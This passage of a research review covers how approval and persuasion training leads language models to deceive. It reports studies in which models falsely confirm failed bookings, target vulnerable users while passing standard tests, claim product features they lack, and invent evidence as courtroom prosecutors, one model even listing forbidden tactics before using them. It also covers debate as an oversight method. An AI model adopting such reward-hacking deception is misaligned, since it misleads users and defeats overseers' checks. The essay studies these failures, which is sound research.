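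The critics object that this experiment doesn't show how often standard RLHF leads models to mislead people. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to do so, or that this has happened in commercial products. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They added that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that not every company can afford to train on long texts. They had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, so they stood by their description of the result as unintended. The critics complained that the paper didn't mention these limits. An appendix does list what the reward models received, and the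 story isn't included, but a reader could easily miss the significance of that omission.

The human results are still valid measurements, and they show that people accepted more wrong answers from these models after training, even though no one had told the models to mislead them. However, the reading experiments don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Their models could rarely work out the right answer and their reward models couldn't recognize it, so the only reliable way to earn more reward was to argue more convincingly. These conditions resemble training on tasks that are too hard for both the model and its judge, which most worry critics of approval training, more than they resemble a company training a chatbot on documents the chatbot can read.

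The corrected experiment is reassuring about accuracy but doesn't settle whether the new model's answers would mislead people. A model can answer more questions correctly and also make its remaining mistakes more convincing. The critics would have had to show people the new model's wrong answers to rule that out.

The programming result is more reliable. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of it. But the reward came from two automatic tests rather than human approval. Those tests agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), so they were a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reviewer. The result is good evidence that training a model to pass shallow checks can produce wrong programs that people accept, but only indirect evidence about training on human ratings.

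### Training on users' own feedback

Developers can also train on ratings from a chatbot's users, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, which are free to collect. Users may be easier to mislead than paid raters, because they reveal their hopes, fears and opinions to the model before rating its reply. A paid rater usually assesses someone else's conversation, which contains no information about the rater.

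Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to win approval in four settings:

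- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, it encouraged them.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it strongly agreed with whatever views they seemed to hold, however extreme.

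The researchers designed the simulated users to reward these behaviours, so the study can't show how common such users are. It tests whether a model trained on biased ratings learns to exploit them. Such ratings are most plausible in the booking case, because even a sensible person might thank a chatbot for a booking without being able to see that it failed.

In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the users seeking advice on personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Targeting earns more approval than encouraging everybody, which would lose approval from the other 98 per cent. Targeting is also hard to detect in an average. If the false acceptance rate rose from 10 to 90 per cent among 2 per cent of users and stayed the same for the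 rest, the overall rate would rise by only 1.6 points.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. After training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

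Targeting requires information about the user, and many chatbots now keep it. Such information can increase sycophancy even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and users were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often this happens in real conversations.

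In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had already released to users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI did so because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI explained that training had put too much weight on short-term signals of what people preferred.

This diagnosis comes from OpenAI itself, and it supports the claim that training can amplify a bias in a commercial product. We can't tell from it how many people came to believe something false. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice and withdraw the update, but the targeted behaviour in the simulations would have been much harder to spot because most users would never have seen it.

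### Do people make worse decisions?

People can be pleased with a chatbot's advice and still regret following it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this gap by simulating an online shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see the prices but not the features. The chatbot can usually see both. The researchers scored each outcome by how well it served the customer:

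- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so that the best purchase scores 1

The researchers trained small Llama models on satisfaction ratings from a larger language model, which played the customers and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' average score fell, eventually below zero. The models had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

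A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by many of the same researchers, measured how often the trained models made such claims. It compared what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product with what it told the customer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
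| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If half of the products had the feature, a claim that a product had it would be right 88 per cent of the time before training and 59 per cent afterwards. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims were less closely tied to those beliefs after training. That is a rough way to measure what a model believes, but it suggests that the model had stopped reporting information it still had, rather than simply becoming confused.

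The trained model also paltered more, meaning it misled people with true statements, such as by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The drop in the customer's score associated with paltering also grew, from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards, the largest for any tactic measured. *Machine Bullshit* used the same trained models as the earlier study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings.

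### Rating advice after the outcome

A customer who rates a chatbot immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues propose waiting until the customer knows the result. Since real outcomes can be slow, expensive or harmful, they simulate them in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. The chatbot gives its advice.
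2. The customer decides what to buy.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the new television turns out not to have an 8K screen.
4. The customer rates the chatbot's service in the light of that outcome.

The chatbot can still make a sale by promising a better outcome than the customer will get, but doing so no longer improves its rating, because the simulation predicts the outcome without using the chatbot's claims. The simulation may still contain mistakes.

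Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people. Each participant tried to buy a product that met a set requirement, with help from one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. They rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

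| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so a developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one, which was trained on hindsight. People who used the one trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. First ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase turned out for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other.

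This is the clearest evidence in these studies that training for approval can lead real people to worse decisions, although the training ratings came from a language model rather than people. In the human study, training on immediate ratings produced much worse advice than training on hindsight ratings. The human study did not include the original model, so the claim that training made advice worse than before rests on simulated customers.

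The shop is also unusually favourable to deception, because customers had no other source of information and the chatbot's reputation did not suffer when they were disappointed. The harm was smaller outside the shop. On a general test of hallucination (higher is better), the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, the original model 0.44 and the model trained on hindsight 0.50. On a test of sycophancy (lower is better), the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, the original 0.685 and the model trained on hindsight 0.667.

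Hindsight works best when an outcome comes quickly and is easy to interpret. A customer can soon find out whether a television has an 8K screen. Someone who follows poor career advice may take years to realize it was poor, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such complicated consequences. When advice changes only what a person believes, as in an argument about history, there may be no later event to reveal a mistake, in which case the simulator would need to already contain the right answer.

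## What models learn when changing minds is the reward

In some experiments, a model must argue for an assigned claim and is rewarded for changing minds. It can't raise its score by choosing a better answer, so these experiments show which methods of persuasion training favours when accuracy isn't rewarded in itself.

### What changed people's political views

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much 19 models changed people's beliefs by arguing for assigned stances on 707 political issues. The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, and conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on beliefs remained.

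The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used the reward model described earlier to pick the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies. The table compares both, in percentage points, with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
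|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 | higher, if later training is the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Reward model picks replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 (GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o) |
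| Personalization | +0.4 | – |

The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training between versions, but outsiders can't tell which change mattered.

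Personalization never added more than one point, even when the model had a participant's demographics, politics and reasons for holding a view. Persuasion techniques from psychology did no better. Moral reframing, which ties a stance to the listener's own values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The best of eight instructions was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which produced an average shift of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested.

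### Why persuading with information isn't automatically safe

Facts and evidence moved people more than emotional or psychological techniques did, which seems encouraging for anyone who wants to reward rational persuasion, but the facts were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed the instruction to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62 per cent were accurate, so a participant would have heard nine or more inaccurate claims.

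Rational persuasion is supposed to rely on facts that the listener can examine, but nobody can examine 25 facts in a nine-minute chat, at about one every 20 seconds. A developer who sorted tactics into rational and manipulative ones would count "presents evidence" as rational, and a model could then use that tactic to deliver a mixture of true and false claims. To catch this, the developer would have to check whether the claims were true.

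It is less clear whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. They also did not find that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of producing so many claims than the cause of the persuasion.

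If so, a developer might filter out the falsehoods and lose little persuasiveness. But it also suggests that being wrong didn't make the model much less convincing to participants, in which case rewarding belief change wouldn't discourage a model from making false claims when it runs out of true facts. The fabrication test was also weak, since a rise of 2.5 points is too small to show much about what a thoroughly dishonest model could achieve.

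The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions, shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. They contained about 22 claims each, of which six or seven (30 per cent) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

### Training a prosecutor

Picking the best of 12 replies can only select from what a model already tends to write, while reinforcement learning changes what it writes. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning in their courtroom game. The game's cases come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which split Old Bailey transcripts from 1674 to 1913 into separate items of evidence. Because each case has a fixed list of evidence, fabrication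 is fairly easy to identify. A claim counts as fabricated if it asserts a specific, checkable fact that appears nowhere in the case.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. The prosecutor saw all the evidence, including anything that helped the defence, and had instructions to be honest about what it presented. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and knew only what the prosecutor chose to tell it. A neutral juror started with a 50 per cent belief in guilt, and a stubborn one with 10 per cent. Training used GRPO, with a reward equal to the change in the juror's belief plus a small formatting bonus. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the prosecutor told the truth.

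After 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror started at 0.1, so its average belief in guilt ended at 0.96. With an average that high, the juror can hardly be telling the guilty from the innocent. If half of the defendants were innocent, its average belief that those defendants were guilty would be at least 0.92, even if it were certain about all the guilty ones.

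Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Smaller models trained against a neutral juror used false information in 73 per cent of games, while those trained against a stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the court records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. The prosecutor also claimed that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt "to over 90%". Wei and colleagues call this belief coercion, or dictating to listeners what they should believe.

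After courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more on two tasks they hadn't trained on. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with known features. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient using five statements, some true and some false. The larger model's count of fabrications more than doubled. A 14-billion-parameter model also became more misaligned after courtroom training.

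### Which tactics paid

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to find out which tactics the reward favoured. In some games they told the prosecutor to use only one of their 42 strategies, and in others let it choose. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some instructions produce better prosecutors, so the researchers subtracted these differences before correlating each strategy with the juror's final belief.

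Misrepresenting evidence, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts in belief, and they grew the most during training. Honest tactics such as logical appeal also correlated with larger shifts. The researchers suggest that because the reward doesn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, training reinforces whichever effective tactic is easiest for a model to discover. For a small model, inventing a witness may well be easier than constructing a better argument from the evidence it has.

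The correlations don't prove that a tactic caused the juror to change its mind, because a prosecutor might fabricate more in games that are already going well. They also differ from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that extra falsehoods didn't help persuade humans. One likely reason is that the juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it did reveal "is always true". This made an invented fact as good as a real one in the game, and the prosecutor could design it to fit the case.

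### Lying or failing to notice?

A model might fabricate because it has learned that lying works, or because it no longer keeps track of what the evidence contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell them apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. One version of the question gave only the case and its evidence. The other returned the model to the point in the conversation where the fabrication occurred and had the judge demand a truthful answer for the court record.

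Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, so the models' falsehoods had become more blatant. Yet the later models were worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications, and all the models did worse when back in the courtroom. Wei and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fabricate because they fail to recognize that they are doing so, not because they are deliberately deceiving.

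The courtroom answers are hard to interpret because a model that calls a claim it made up true may be staying in character as a prosecutor. The plain question avoids most of that problem, and errors rose there too. But a model's failure to recognize a falsehood when asked about it later doesn't show that the same failure caused the model to produce it.

### Attempts to make the prosecutor honest

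To better test the hallucination explanation, Wei and colleagues repaired the model's ability to spot fabrications and checked whether it stopped making them. They added a second training task in which the prosecutor labelled statements as true or false. The false statements included real evidence with one detail changed, so the model couldn't rely on length or style. Its accuracy at identifying fabrications became nearly perfect, but this did little to reduce its use of the misaligned strategies that earned reward.

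The researchers also tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable, showing it good examples, and penalizing bad behaviour. The examples were 614 conversations in which their auditor, the model that checks for misaligned strategies, had found none. The percentages below are for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B respectively.

| Intervention | Misaligned strategies per game | Effect on persuasion, or other drawback |
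|---|---|---|
| Detailed list of allowed and forbidden strategies | −6%, −14% before reinforcement learning | Benefit fades as training proceeds |
| List plus the model's own clean examples | −19%, −27% before reinforcement learning | Benefit fades as training proceeds |
| List plus clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45%, −16% before reinforcement learning | Benefit fades, though some remains |
| List plus a penalty of 0.3 per misaligned strategy | −57%, −55% after 200 steps | Belief shift rises by only 27%, 26% |
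| List, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty | −72%, −61% after 200 steps | Belief shift rises by 31%, 48.5% |
| Training to detect fabrications | Almost unchanged | Detection improves, behaviour doesn't |

Instructions and examples had little lasting effect when belief change remained the only substantial reward. In some games, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its speech to the juror.

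The penalty worked much better, but it made the prosecutor less persuasive than the original training had. The original training, which started from a simpler prompt, had increased the belief shift by about 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger one. Combining the penalty with examples from a stronger model gave the best trade-off, comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The model's own clean examples added little, perhaps because it already had the honest techniques they contained. The broad pattern held with a different model as the juror, and the penalty also reduced misaligned strategies in the house and nutrition tasks.

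Most of the improvement came from reduced use of coercive strategies, while distortive ones, such as false information, were harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty depends on whether the prosecutor used each strategy in a game, not how often. The first fabrication incurs a penalty of 0.3, but a model that has already invented one witness can invent five more with no further penalty. Penalizing every fabricated claim would remove that loophole.

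The auditor that set the penalty also measured the result, so a model could appear to improve by learning to evade the auditor. People who reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations agreed with 95 per cent of them. Two of the four models in that sample had trained with the penalty, which is some reassurance, but only for 100 of the 200 steps. Because the list omits cherry-picking, a prosecutor could get a perfect score and still give the juror a badly incomplete account.

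### When preference training added nothing

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found no clear benefit from rewarding persuasion after supervised training. They tested texts by small Llama models on 835 people in the US. The original model refused to make texts more persuasive even with most of its refusals removed, so the researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites to make it comply. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a public Anthropic dataset. Finally, they applied preference optimization to pairs of arguments for the same claim, which raises the probability of the argument that had changed more minds relative to the other.

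Each participant read texts on ten political issues, from one of the three training stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. The average change in attitude was 0.103 after the conspiracy training, 0.178 after supervised training on arguments, and 0.185 after preference optimization. Supervised training therefore had a modest effect (d = 0.30, where d is the difference in means divided by the spread between participants), and preference optimization added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

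Preference optimization may still make models more persuasive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect, calculated from the published means and spreads, runs from a small loss to a gain about three-quarters as large as the one from supervised training. Dalmiere and colleagues note that they would need a different test to conclude that the two models were equivalent. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the supervised examples, so the model may already have learned most of what it could learn from the pairs.

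The difference from Wei and colleagues' result probably has more to do with how the models learned. The Llama model was trained on comparisons of existing arguments and got no feedback on its own. The prosecutor tried thousands of new arguments and got a juror's reaction to each, so it could discover tactics that weren't in any dataset. Dalmiere and colleagues also made very small updates in the preference stage, and chose their training settings based on how coherent a judge model found the output, not how persuasive it was. Their human readers could disbelieve what they read, while the Old Bailey juror was instructed not to.

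Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite with human participants, where imitation didn't help but a reward model did. The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a normal conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just finished three rounds of training on conspiracy websites. Training on well-formed arguments may have partly repaired the damage from those websites, but it is hard to tell without a group that read texts by the original model.

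The experiment may also not have been very sensitive. GPT-4's texts, though written to persuade and tailored to each reader, moved people no more than the neutral texts did. By contrast, in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by about seven points. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study. They also report attitude change but not accuracy, so their results can't show whether a more persuasive model also told more falsehoods.

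### How far to trust a simulated listener

A model learns what moves the listener it trains against, so the design of a simulated listener partly determines what the model learns. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a listener much less credulous than the Old Bailey juror. It had hidden worries, kept objecting until the persuader resolved them, and could end the conversation if the persuader merely repeated a point or applied pressure. The researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for getting the listener to agree, for using suitable strategies, and for each turn that improved the listener's attitude. They measured attitude by asking the listener yes-or-no questions that the persuader never saw.

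The trained model won full agreement in 52.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 25.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models. It opened about 80 per cent of conversations by asking about the listener's concerns, then offered concrete plans and asked for a decision. Persuasion training can apparently reinforce good habits, although the researchers had prompted the model to ask first, and one part of the reward favoured doing so. The reward did not depend on whether the model's plans and evidence were real. When the researchers rewarded only improvements in attitude, the listener became more receptive but fully agreed just 19.2 per cent of the time.

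Listeners also differ in how easily they are persuaded. The same trained persuader won over GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 per cent of conversations and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45 per cent. Cheng and You found even larger differences. Before any training, a single message from their small model moved one listener by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and did not move another at all. A score from one simulated listener is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a model is in general.

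Language models are also poor at predicting which arguments change a person's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not, and asked eight models to judge each reply as if they had written the original post. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Perfect agreement isn't a fair standard, because a second person would also disagree with the original poster quite often. Still, the models agreed with one another far more than with the people, which suggests that they share a distinct idea of what is convincing.

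Both people and models favoured longer replies and replies with links, but people preferred replies that brought in new material, while models preferred those that stayed close to the original post. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A model trained to persuade such a listener might learn to display credentials and sources, real or invented, more than a human audience would reward.

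One way to make simulated listeners more realistic is to give them known human biases. Cheng and colleagues use several mathematical models of how people revise beliefs, including one that, for a guilty-or-innocent question, amounts to

odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard for a rational listener. Someone with a β below 1 reacts too little to evidence. Suppose a juror thinks guilt is 10 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 9) and hears testimony with a strength of 81. A Bayesian juror ends at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A juror with a β of 0.5 treats the evidence as if its strength were 9 and ends at even odds.

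Large models could follow such rules when instructed to, but small ones needed training. Small persuaders trained against a mixture of these listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Better simulations would therefore help both evaluators and anyone who wants to train a more persuasive model. They wouldn't address the trust problem in the courtroom game, because a biased juror who believes every exhibit is genuine can still be misled by an invented one.

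Persuasive skill learned on simulated listeners can carry over to people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, who chose between two messages, and the models learned from the majority's choices. In the sales task, simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's 55.9 per cent of the time, and human participants did so 56.2 per cent of the time (520 of 925 choices).

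El and Zou also found more misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content after training in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the other two, the Llama model's social media posts contained less disinformation than before. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. In the sales pitches that people judged, misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches. That is too small to explain a six-point gain in human buyers' preference, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else.

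## Does hearing both sides protect a judge?

Debate can improve a training reward only if it improves the judge's verdicts. Researchers can test this without training debaters, by having people or models argue over a question with a known answer and counting how often the judge answers correctly. They usually compare debate with consultancy and with a judge who answers unaided. In most of these experiments, researchers assign the sides and have someone defend the wrong answer as often as the right one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

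### Early experiments with human debaters

The earliest tests found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write convincing explanations for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Reading both explanations did not help people who hadn't read the full text choose correctly. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

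Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using skilled debaters, longer exchanges and judges who couldn't read the text being debated. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories and could show the judge short quotations verified by the software. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.

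Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, while dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. The opponent made no detectable difference, because an opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that the consultant is lying.

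The human comparison is weakened by its timing, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. The ten-point gap was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Their review of the judges' mistakes suggests that debate could work better, since in 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. But in 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, which a more skilful debater might not be able to prevent.

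### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters help the judge. They used the same kind of story, but with models as debaters. They measured a debater's persuasiveness by its win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picked its answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. Measuring win rate doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could use it as a reward.

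They converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 200-point lead therefore means winning about 76 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave each model separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. The difference between the two ratings shows how much of an advantage a model gets from defending the correct answer.

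Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to make the debaters more persuasive without training them. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive one. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo could not see the story. Having a model criticize and then revise a draft raised persuasiveness less. The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions of each argument. The table shows how often judges were right.

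| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5 per cent of the time when it could read the story, so debate made up for much, but not all, of what the judge was missing. Asking the debaters questions didn't improve people's accuracy.

As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of defending the correct answer grew and the model judge became more accurate. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Because consultants defend each answer equally often,

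consultant's win rate = (t + f)/2

judge's accuracy = (1 + t − f)/2,

where t and f are again the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. A consultant can raise both rates at once, and if it became so persuasive that both reached 1, the judge would be right only half the time. Two equally skilled debaters can't both win more often. When the judge picks the wrong answer less, it must pick the correct one more, so extra skill changes accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other.

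In these debates, greater persuasiveness helped the correct side more, probably because the stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and a story usually contains better quotations for the correct answer. When the researchers allowed only quotations, the judge did much better than when debaters could also argue in their own words. When they allowed only arguments, the judge did worse. So improving a debater partly meant making it better at finding evidence.

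Khan and colleagues suggest that the pattern in consultancy may come from RLHF. It had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve arguments for the wrong ones. The same training may also have made debate look more effective than it is, because models assigned the wrong answer often conceded. The researchers reduced these concessions by choosing plausible wrong answers, but a model willing to lie without hesitation would have been a harder test.

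The trend towards greater accuracy with more persuasive debaters also comes only from model judges. People judged only the most persuasive debaters, so their 88 per cent accuracy shows that debate beat consultancy, not that more persuasive debaters helped people more. The researchers also acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

### When the judge can see everything

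When the judge can't see the text, the debaters can easily help by telling the judge what it says. Supervising a more capable AI system may be different, because a judge might have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out the answer.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions, including reading, mathematics, logic, science and questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the same model or one of three weaker ones judged. When the researchers assigned the answers, debate beat consultancy on every set. That is a fairly easy test for debate to pass, because half the consultants argued for something false. The harder test is whether the judge does better than it would alone.

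When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better when they read the article themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly from debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than when they answered directly. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which were no more capable than it was.

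Kenton and colleagues also found only weak support for the idea that more persuasive debaters help the judge. Correct answers were easier to defend, but when the judge could see everything the debaters could, this advantage didn't clearly grow with a debater's rating. Picking the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but didn't significantly raise the judge's accuracy. The strong trend in the story debates may therefore depend on the judge's need for quotations.

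Debate looked more useful when a model chose its own answer, as it would in training. A judge who heard only that model accepted its wrong answers about as readily as its correct ones, so t − f was close to zero. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the correct ones.

Such a change can lower the judge's accuracy and still improve the reward. Suppose a model is right 88 per cent of the time, as Gemini was on the reading questions, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of its answers, right or wrong (the acceptance rates here are invented). The judge's verdicts are then correct 80 per cent of the time. If an opponent lowers the acceptance rate to 82 per cent for right answers (t) and 50 per cent for wrong ones (f), the verdicts are correct only 78 per cent of the time, but the share of rewarded answers that are wrong falls from 12 per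 cent to under 8. On the reading questions, overall accuracy was also higher without an opponent.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model that could see the problem and the solution judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with the same set-up without the critic.

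They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for identifying correct answers and a score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. They also reviewed a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution or just summarized what the speakers said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, without → with a critic |
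|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
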